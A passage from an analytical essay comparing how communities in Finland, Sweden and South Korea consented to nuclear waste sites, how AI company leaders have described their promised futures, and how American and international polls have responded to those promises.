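Eurajoki also bargained with Posiva and the reactors' owner in the late 1990s, according to *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo, 2008). Posiva agreed to lease a manor house that the municipality had used as an old people's home, and the municipality got a loan to build a new home. *Local negotiation on compensation siting of the spent nuclear fuel repository* reports that researchers could not study the talks in detail until May 2006, when a court decision made the minutes available. Residents presumably could not read the minutes either when their council voted.

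The municipality's mayor, Lakaniemi (2023), says that after more than forty years of communication, people in nuclear municipalities are much better informed about nuclear issues than the rest of the country. That is plausible, but much of the information came from a company that wanted residents' agreement and a council that benefits from the industry. *Community divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen, 2010) discusses two explanations for local support. People may depend too heavily on the industry to oppose it, or they may know it well enough to judge it for themselves. A postal survey in June 2008 suggested that women and less well-off residents were more likely to reject the repository.

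In a presentation to a Canadian community, published as the Municipality of South Bruce's *Local Community Involvement*, Finnish hosts say that the veto and the safety assessment by STUK, the nuclear safety regulator, are the most important parts of Finland's nuclear law. Twenty-six years after the council's vote, in August 2026, STUK found no safety obstacle to an operating licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026).

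In 1992 the Swedish nuclear waste company SKB wrote to every municipality in the country seeking volunteers to host a waste repository (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management*, 2007). Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, allowed preliminary studies and then held local referendums. Both voted no, and SKB left and turned to places that already had nuclear facilities.

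Two of these, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, became finalists for the repository. In 2009 they agreed with SKB and its owners on development support worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters would go to the municipality that was not chosen, so the money was not simply a fee for taking the waste. SKB then chose Östhammar.

In 2018 an environmental court asked for more evidence that the copper canisters would last, and Östhammar cancelled a planned local referendum. SKB supplied the evidence in 2019. In October 2020 the council voted 38 to 7 not to veto the repository, according to *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, by MKG, an environmental group that had doubts about the haste. Residents had no direct vote, but 82% of respondents to an annual poll supported the plan, according to *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*.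 The government granted SKB a licence in January 2022.

Swedish law lets the government override a local veto in exceptional cases if the national interest requires it. SKB's withdrawal from Storuman and Malå still suggests that a local refusal had real force.

### From Buan to Gyeongju

South Korea had tried for years to impose a waste site or persuade a community to accept one. In July 2003 the head of Buan county offered the island of Wido, although the county council had rejected the idea. Many islanders expected cash payments, which the government then ruled out. Protests lasted for months and some residents attacked the county head. In February 2004 residents organised their own referendum, in which 92% voted no on a turnout of 72%. The government did not recognise the result, but it eventually gave up on Buan.

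The government then made several changes at once. A new law allowed official local referendums. The government also separated low- and intermediate-level waste, such as used gloves and filters, from far more radioactive spent fuel, and banned any spent fuel facility from the same site. *South Korean nuclear waste dump vote*, published by an anti-nuclear group in Nuke Info Tokyo, lists the incentives as a special subsidy of about 300 billion won, fees for each delivery of waste and the relocation of a company's head office.

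Four places in South Korea applied to host a nuclear waste storage facility and held votes on the same day in November 2005. The place with the highest share of yes votes would get the facility, provided enough people voted. All four voted yes, with majorities ranging from 67.5% in Pohang to 89.5% in Gyeongju, an ancient capital with a nuclear power station nearby. *Gyeongju, South Korea wins competitive referendum for waste storage facility*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, puts the subsidy at $288 million, or roughly $1,000 for each of the city's approximately 270,000 residents. The India Environment Portal's *Give us our nuclear dump* (2005) quotes a resident who said that laws protecting the city's ancient monuments had restricted development for almost forty years.

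Gyeongju's voters may not have known enough about the site. In 2009 the builders postponed its opening because the rock was weaker than they expected. The site has since opened, and a second stage, for low-level waste, received final approval in March 2026.

The government was slower to keep its side of the agreement. In 2025 the city council was still demanding support fees of 8.5 billion won a year that it said the state had promised when choosing the site, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongju City Council Issues Statement from National Project Promotion*. The mayor told the Asia Business Daily that the government should apologise for failing to remove the city's high-level waste by 2016. That waste comes from the power station and was not part of the 2005 site, but the government had won people over partly by promising to keep the two separate.

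### When payment supports consent and when it buys it

It would be unfair to ask a host community to bear a risk for nothing so that people elsewhere can have electricity. Payment doesn't in itself make the residents' consent suspect, just as a miner can consent to dangerous work for higher wages. It becomes a problem when it replaces information or when people can't afford to refuse it.

Gyeongju's vote had some of the second problem. The state had limited the city's development for decades and then offered it money and jobs in return for taking waste. The contest also made refusal harder, because a city that voted no would lose the subsidy to a rival. If the rival was next door, residents of the city that refused might live near the waste without being paid for it. People in neighbouring Ulsan, some of whom lived close to the Gyeongju site, had no vote.

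Östhammar had more freedom, at least formally. It could have stopped the project after courts and regulators had examined it, and the 2009 agreement gave the larger share of the money to the municipality that wasn't chosen. However, MKG points out that Östhammar relied heavily on nuclear jobs and that SKB had supported local sport and culture. When an employer funds local life in this way, people can feel uncomfortable opposing it even if nobody threatens them.

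Money can also reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village shortlisted for a nuclear waste site, whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes. When the interviewers added a yearly payment to each resident, only about 25% did. Some people may have been willing to accept the risk as a duty but not for money, and others may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous. These were survey answers rather than votes, and the Korean cities responded to money very differently.

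For a waste store or a data centre, it probably matters whether the risk is assessed before payment is offered. When a council negotiates the payment in public after an independent regulator has judged the risk, the money compensates people for a danger they have had a chance to understand. An earlier offer gives them a reason not to ask about the danger. The payment must also be enforceable, because a town can no longer withdraw its agreement once thousands of drums of waste are underground.

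### What seems to have mattered most

Precise promises did not reliably win votes. Austrians rejected a finished power station whose output engineers could state exactly, while Californians twice approved borrowing for cures that nobody could specify. Precision mattered more after the vote, because it made it easier to check whether a promise had been kept. Gyeongju's council can name the yearly fee it says the state owes. Californians cannot make a similar claim about an overdue cure, because no specific cure was promised.

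The role of trust is harder to assess. Eurajoki, Östhammar and Gyeongju all had nuclear facilities before they accepted waste, whereas Storuman, Malå and Buan had none. People may come to trust an industry they know, but economic dependence on it would explain the pattern just as well. Familiarity can't have been essential, because Pohang, Gunsan and Yeongdeok, which lost the Korean contest to Gyeongju, also voted yes and had no reactors of their own.

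The right to refuse is the factor most likely to have mattered, though mainly for the quality of the agreement. Storuman and Malå said no peacefully and SKB went elsewhere, while people in Buan, who had no such right, fought for months. South Korea had already increased its offers of compensation before Buan, so money without a vote had failed. But the government then introduced a vote and changed the payments and the type of waste at the same time, so we can't tell from one success which change was decisive.

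In every case, there is little direct evidence of what yes voters knew. Swedish councillors had the best chance to learn about the risks, after years of technical review. Gyeongju's voters knew that the waste was radioactive but probably not that the rock was poor. California's voters knew much more about the price than about the odds of success.

These cases are also a poor sample of public opinion about technology. Governments usually hold a referendum when a project is already in dispute. Kreisky, for example, called Austria's only after parliament had failed to agree. Austria held no vote in 1969, when the government first approved the plant and would probably have won easily. Referendums therefore make the public look more hostile to technology in general than it is. Siting agreements have the opposite bias, because developers look for willing hosts. In Finland the search for sites considered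 whether municipalities were likely to accept, and in Sweden SKB turned to Östhammar only after other places had refused.

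## What AI developers have promised

The heads of the largest AI companies have used essays, company plans and interviews to describe the future they hope to bring about, and one of the essays runs to well over 10,000 words. Critics who still complain that the industry has no vision are therefore wrong, though they are right that it is vague on some subjects. Developers have offered dates, mechanisms and even percentages for medicine and science, but they have been much less exact about who will have an income, a job or political power.

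### The main texts

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could defeat most diseases within a few years of becoming powerful enough. He had mostly avoided discussing AI's potential benefits until then because he thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks. He also worried about sounding like a propagandist or a prophet, and about putting readers off with science fiction. He wrote the essay because he thought that people needed hope as well as fear, and that "a concrete vision does more to advance discussion" than a heavily hedged one.

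Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that AI systems would produce new insights in 2026, robots would do real-world tasks in 2027, and intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The first prediction has come true, at least in mathematics. A year later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that OpenAI's goals are to build an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth while working to share the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

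In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone their own superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. He said rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole". In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he described a personal agent that works day and night, a tutor "with a PhD in every subject", and tools for starting businesses.

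Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have made their best-known promises in interviews and on stage. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering. He has also predicted a "universal high income". Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so".

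### Seven questions for each developer

The table compares what the five have said. The comparison is a little unfair to Musk and Hassabis, because an interview leaves less room for detail than an essay.

| Question | Amodei | Altman and OpenAI | Zuckerberg | Musk | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What benefit? | Cures for most physical and mental illness, growth in poor countries | Faster science, abundant intelligence and energy | Personal agents, tutors, new businesses, cures | Plentiful goods, optional work | Cures for all disease |
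| For whom? | Everyone, though poor countries may lag | Everyone on Earth | Everyone, with free versions for billions | Everyone | Everyone |
| By when? | 5–10 years after "powerful AI" | AI doing much of OpenAI's research by March 2028, abundance in the 2030s | Superintelligence in "the next few years" | 10–20 years from 2025 | Perhaps about 2035 |
| By what steps? | Detailed for biology, sketchy for work | Automate AI research, make AI safe, then make it cheap | Give superintelligence to everyone | AI and robots do the work | AI models biology and designs drugs |
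| At what risk? | Surveillance, propaganda, inequality | Lost jobs, concentrated power, loss of control | Lost jobs, cyber and biological attacks, concentrated power | A 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity | Misuse and loss of control |
| Who decides? | Democracies set the terms | Society sets "broad bounds", with an international body | Each user | Not stated | International bodies |
| How would we know it failed? | Disease and death rates, but with no fixed start date | One date for research, no measure of shared gains | Few measures outside data centres | People still need to work in 2045 | Major diseases remain in 2035 |

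None of the five hides that there are risks. Altman's 2025 essay said that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that the alignment problem, how to make AI reliably pursue what people want, still needed solving. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (Ars Technica, 2026) therefore summarised it unfairly as the view that AI is "all upside", though Altman did give these dangers little space. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi thanked Altman for publishing the essay but objected that it was meant to convince readers everything would be fine when the default outcome was bad. The first of the two steps in Altman's plan is to solve alignment, but he did not explain how.

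Developers have written more about risk since then. Zuckerberg wrote three sentences about it in 2025, but in 2026 he discussed jobs, data centres, cyberattacks and biological weapons at length. Amodei published a sequel to his hopeful essay in January 2026 to detail the dangers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, refused to release its 1965 accident study. Still, someone who read only Amodei's first essay would have learned much less about the dangers than someone who read both.

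### Incomes and jobs

Amodei was frank about where he was guessing. He wrote that he was less confident that AI could fix inequality and economic growth than that it could invent technologies, since economies depend so heavily on human choices. He still offered a number, as a "dream scenario". If poor countries grew by 20% a year, he wrote, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's current income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, ten years of growth gives:

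$2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400

That is close to China's roughly $13,000, but after five years the figure would be only about $5,000. Amodei's 20% was also for growth in total output, and the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so output per person would reach about $9,700 after ten years.

He gave no comparable figure for people in rich countries whose work AI could do better and more cheaply. He suggested that the answer might include a basic income, or an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people, and said he had kept the discussion short because of "a lack of clear answers".

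Altman was once much more specific. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and paying the proceeds to citizens. He estimated that each American adult would get about $13,500 a year within a decade. In 2025 he wrote that the world would be rich enough to "seriously entertain new policy ideas", but he didn't name any. The 2026 plan with Pachocki also has no mechanism for sharing the gains. Altman and Pachocki also seem to understate past income growth. They compare AI to electricity and write that average income, after inflation, rose by about 50% by the end of the 20th century, but output per person in the United States more than quadrupled between the 1920s and 2000.

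OpenAI had by then published its mechanisms elsewhere. According to The Decoder, its policy paper of April 2026 proposed a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also lists safety nets that would start automatically among the proposals. A parliament could vote on these policies, but they are proposals for governments, so OpenAI would not break a promise if no country adopted them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page introducing the paper, calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and invites people to choose among them through the democratic process.

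Zuckerberg predicted that AI would increase employment over time. He argued that computing power will always be limited, so using AI to invent new things will be more profitable than using it to automate existing jobs. This could be right if inventions keep creating work that people do better than machines. But he did not say why companies would hire people for the new jobs if superintelligence could do those too.

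### Who would hold power

Zuckerberg's answer to most dangers is a balance of power. He wrote that a superintelligent lawyer would give one person an unfair advantage in court if nobody else had one, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone did. This argument holds only if the lawyers are about equally good. Yet Meta plans to offer free versions and auction extra computing power. A tenant using the free version might face a landlord who had bought a hundred times as much computing power. The tenant could still be better off than today, when she may have no lawyer, but the gap between her and the landlord might not shrink.

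Amodei thought AI might favour dictators because it is useful for propaganda and surveillance. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and offer its benefits to countries that supported the coalition. He recommended this strategy by comparing it to Atoms for Peace. He did not discuss the Indian bomb, but his coalition would face a similar problem, since a country that receives advanced AI for medicine may find military uses for it.

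He also worried about people who refuse AI's benefits. He thought it would be wrong to coerce them, and he expected most to adopt the technology eventually, as people usually do with consumer products. He gave nuclear power as an example of a technology that "regulations or misplaced fears" had held back. His example makes some public refusals look like mistakes, although in the United States cost did more than fear to stop orders for new reactors.

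OpenAI's newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), deals with power most directly. In it, Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, points out that the limits are supposed to be "evolving" and calls this a fancy way of saying there are none. Downes overstates this a little, because the company suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. But an evolving limit restrains a company only if someone else decides when to change it.

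### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei's medical prediction is the most carefully argued promise in any of these texts. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine will make the progress that people alone would have made in 50 to 100 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

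Amodei's argument starts from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He estimates that about one appears each year and that together they drive more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make most of them, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that millions of brilliant virtual biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

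Amodei doesn't go further than that because experiments have to wait for cells to grow and animals to age. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years, six for thinking and design and four for experiments and trials that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the treatment still takes 4.6 years, so it arrives only about twice as fast. Amodei replies that AI could pursue hundreds of treatments at once, so ten times as many might arrive even if each still took years. But in this example, only projects begun in the first five months would finish within a five-year window, so the promise depends heavily on how long trials take.

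Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through clinical trials in about a year, and he cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. Those vaccines were unusually easy to test because Covid was spreading so fast that researchers could see within months whether vaccinated people caught it less often. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, one of the advances he predicts, researchers would have to follow healthy people for years, unless they find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts the disease.

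Amodei also makes measurable predictions in the essay. He thinks AI could reduce cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, noting that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% reduction would take about 148 years, which is longer than the compressed century, though "elimination of most cancer" would fit within it. He also expects human lifespan to double to about 150 years, but admits in a footnote that it may not be possible to tell within the ten years whether this has happened.

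Nobody can yet say whether the main promise has been kept, because its deadline depends on when powerful AI arrives, and it is unclear whether it has. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would put the deadline between 2031 and 2036. AI systems now meet parts of his definition, such as working alone on long tasks. But in June 2026 Altman and Pachocki still only hoped that AI would do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which suggests they did not think they had what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If powerful AI arrives in 2030, the deadline moves to 2040, and any further delay would move it again.

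Early results in medicine fit both Amodei's optimism and the doubts about trials, because they show that AI can speed up drug design while trials still take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a drug for it, and had a candidate after about 18 months. *Nature Medicine* published the first trial in patients in June 2025, more than four years later. Patients on the highest dose breathed somewhat better after 12 weeks, but the trial had only 71 participants. Insilico did this without the powerful AI that Amodei's prediction assumes, so it doesn't test that prediction.

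His claim about discoveries would be a better early test. If AI works as he expects, biologists should soon report about ten breakthroughs a year on the scale of CRISPR. But they might disagree about which ones count, and his own example shows that people can take 25 years to see what a discovery is good for.

### Dates and prices that changed

Dated promises are easier to check, but companies can revise them before the date comes. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 it expected only that AI might do a good part of its research "in tandem" with people. The new goal is easier to reach, but the change isn't necessarily an admission of failure. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be dangerous, so the new goal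 may also be safer.

Other dates were vague from the start. Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age* quotes Altman's 2024 blog post of the same name, which said superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Depending on whether "a few" means two, three or five, that period ends in March 2030, December 2032 or 2038.

Altman has also revived a phrase Lewis Strauss used in 1954, writing in 2025 that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within grasp. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the goal in March 2026. He argues that once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for nearly 20,000 queries.

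As with Strauss's promise, energy is only part of the cost. Developers must also pay for chips, buildings and staff, at least until robots have replaced most of that labour. If intelligence becomes cheap, people will use far more of it, for example by leaving agents to run for days. Zuckerberg's plan to auction computing power assumes it will stay scarce enough to need a price.

### Whether the industry needs a better story

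People inside the industry have complained about its message. Amodei called it "critical to have a genuinely inspiring vision of the future". Zuckerberg wrote in his 2026 essay that he was surprised so many AI developers talk of doom, and asked why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. This is a fair question for some of his competitors, who usually answer that someone will build it anyway, so it had better be someone careful. That answer gives people a reason to fear rival developers but doesn't describe a life they would want.

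Other critics accept that developers have offered visions but find little in them. TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* complains that the essay lacks "substance" and sees a contradiction between Zuckerberg's attack on centralised power and his wish for America, its allies and Meta to lead. The complaint about substance is only partly right, because Zuckerberg made several concrete commitments about data centres, including restoring more water than Meta uses by 2030, and reported that teachers in one Louisiana parish had received a $50,000 bonus from the tax revenue. He was much vaguer about what superintelligence will do for people who do not live near Meta's data centres.

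OpenAI's policy paper drew the opposite criticism, that the company was promising too much for its own ends. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, wrote that the document "fixates on possibility" while the company prepares to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported in April that critics saw the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company that asks for a new tax system can look responsible while opposing a modest safety rule that might pass.

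Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* accepts that suspicion of OpenAI's motives is warranted but takes the company's paper seriously because public bodies have produced nothing as comprehensive. This seems right about who has been doing the work, but it doesn't follow that a company should be doing it. Amodei himself thought it dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", and suggested that experts in biology, economics and international relations write a better version of his essay.

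Some researchers and campaigners have tried to write their own positive visions. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from AI, held a contest for plausible and hopeful accounts of a 2045 in which AGI had existed for several years. Entrants had to supply a timeline and stories about daily life. The institute's head, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, now argues for stopping short of superintelligence. In a reply to Zuckerberg in August, he described a "pro-human path" of scientific breakthroughs with "controllable AI tools" and asked governments to pause advanced AI development, according to Fortune (2026). His version keeps many of the same promised benefits, but leaves open how many of the cures on Amodei's list would still arrive without the more powerful systems, and how much later.

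### Company visions as imaginaries

Scholars have begun to study these texts as sociotechnical imaginaries. Much of this work, including Barkett's, is close reading, which is good for revealing what authors take for granted. Scholars usually find that these authors treat the technology's arrival as settled. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Amodei did write that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", but he fits the second part of this description less well because he also wanted governments and outside experts involved.

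Zuckerberg and Altman both present the future as a continuation of the past. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that he compares AI to earlier disruptive inventions, each followed by more widely shared prosperity, health and freedom. Altman and Pachocki tell a story about power lines reaching a rural American town. These comparisons have some force, since people feared many earlier technologies that turned out well. But earlier inventions could not set their own goals or do research to improve themselves, and the developers' most ambitious promises depend on AI being different in that way.

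Belsunces Gonçalves's idea of deep hype, meaning promises of civilisational change that nobody can check, fits only some of these texts. It fits Musk's claim that money will stop mattering fairly well, but fits Amodei's predictions about specific diseases poorly, because doctors could check most of those if they knew when the predicted period began.

Institutions have begun to take up the developers' vision, as Jasanoff's definition of an imaginary requires, though this doesn't show whether the public shares it. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", then lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, including faster permits for data centres. Once governments have paid for data centres and power lines, such plans could lead to the lock-in that *The Stories We Govern By*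 found in national AI strategies.

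## How the public has responded to the promises about AI

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people, about one in seven worldwide, use its products every week. In the United States, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) found that about 60% of 5,660 adults had used an AI service in the previous week. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national survey published on 30 September 2026, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected the opposite.

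These results are compatible because someone who asks a chatbot to check a letter can accept the chatbot without accepting an AI that could do her whole job. She may not fully trust the chatbot either. A March 2026 survey found that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most of the time (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Using AI also seems to do little to make people hopeful about it. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of American adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, as did 80% of those who had used a chatbot in the past week. Many Europeans rejected genetically modified food because they saw no use for it, but that can't be the main reason for hostility to AI, since so many of its critics use it.

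### How American opinion has changed

The longest useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The table combines the overall results from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) with the figures for young adults from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
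|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

The share who were mainly concerned rose by 15 points in under five years, but 14 of those points came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The 2021 question used different wording, describing AI as programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. The change in wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because Pew had already made it by December 2022, when the result was almost the same as in 2021.

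Since 2023 the share of adults who are mainly concerned about AI has barely changed, but young adults have become much more worried. They used to be the least concerned age group, and now 55% of them are mainly concerned. The share of all adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

Other pollsters found a longer decline in public opinion of AI. YouGov found that negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). The difference may come from Pew's middle option, which more than a third of people choose. Or people who were already mainly concerned in 2023 may have become more strongly opposed, which Pew's question would not measure.

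*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October survey of more than 7,300 adults. Those who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 points, but those who didn't expect it to create more jobs outnumbered those who did by 30 points.

Many Americans are less convinced than AI developers about what AI will do for science. In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mostly about the future, which is the subject of the developers' essays.

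### Countries with more favourable publics

Americans are unusually wary of AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 cited an Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese figure is probably too high, because Ipsos's online respondents there are more urban and educated than the population, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Still, sampling is unlikely to explain the whole 44-point gap.

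The economist Paul Kedrosky offers an explanation in an essay summarised in *Everyone agrees that you hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Norwegians who lose their jobs receive about 67% of their previous wages while they look for work, and Germans about 60%. Americans usually get much less and may also lose their family's health insurance, so a prediction of mass unemployment should frighten them more.

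A nine-country survey reported in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) partly supports this. In it, 50% of Americans said AI already harms society, compared with 46% of Britons and 35% of continental Europeans. The pattern could reflect differences in safety nets, since Britons keep their health care when they lose a job but receive low unemployment benefits. Alarming news coverage could explain it equally well, as Britons read much of the same news in English as Americans do. Italy fits neither explanation, because Italians were about as worried as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey. Dessewffy warns against treating continental Europeans as enthusiasts, noting that more than 40% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know.

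### The futures that developers call success

Most polls ask about AI in general or about its dangers. In November 2026, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presented a poll about what might happen if AI goes well. The firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that, according to Teslo, AI companies describe as success.

Sixty-five percent of respondents rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Fifty-nine percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Fifty-eight percent said they would press a button that would stop AI from advancing.

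Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". The result about work supports this for Elon Musk's promise that work will become optional, but less so for Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that AI will increase employment. Leading developers have not stressed legal rights for AI as a benefit. None of these seven results is about curing disease, the most detailed promise in Dario Amodei's first essay. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September CBS News poll, Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs. Teslo similarly limits the claim, saying people reject these visions "at least on the socio-economic dimension".

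Other surveys support the result about work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose survey of 12,000 people. Even among young people and non-voters, the groups most attracted to a life without paid work, fewer than 30% thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests instead. In the Elon University survey, 70% of workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose.

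People gave similar answers to an open-ended question. In April 2026, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked voters how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI does more of the work. Many of the nearly 1,000 who answered wrote about care and human connection or recommended skilled trades, and some questioned whether income should still depend on work.

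### The criticism of Blue Rose and the effect of wording

Blue Rose Research, which works mainly for Democrats, presented a different set of results in March 2026 in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, attacked it in *Polling as Propaganda*.

ITIF's best point is that the poll offered false choices. One question asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or incentives for tech companies, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Fifty-eight percent chose the workers and 20% the companies. Neither option suited people who think AI will benefit both. ITIF was also right that the report had a partisan purpose, since the report's final slide compares how well different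 videos increase support for Democrats. One example script claimed, with no credible basis, that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years.

ITIF's charge that Blue Rose primed people with language about an economy "rigged for the elite" is weaker, because Blue Rose asked about this in a December 2025 survey and asked its main AI questions in January and March 2026. The report also printed the almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) close to its more alarming results, with a breakdown by age and race, though ITIF complained that it had played this split down.

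How optimistic people say they are about AI depends heavily on the wording of the question. In January, Blue Rose asked how people felt about AI's long-term impact on "society as a whole", and 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. In March it asked about the "future development" of AI, and 44% were optimistic, while pessimism was almost the same. Many people seem to have no firm view and will call themselves optimistic if the question makes it easy.

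The word "AI" may make people sound more worried. In the March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the first figure should not be higher.

These criticisms don't automatically apply to the November poll, but the question about the button has a similar problem to the false choices, because it gives people no option to slow AI down without stopping it. The table compares several ways of asking how far AI should go.

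| Poll | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose, January 2026 | The current pace of AI | 57% too fast, 26% about right, 2% too slow |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Slowing or stopping development | Americans preferred to slow it |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options on the pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Blue Rose, November 2026 | A button that stops AI advancing | 58% would press it |

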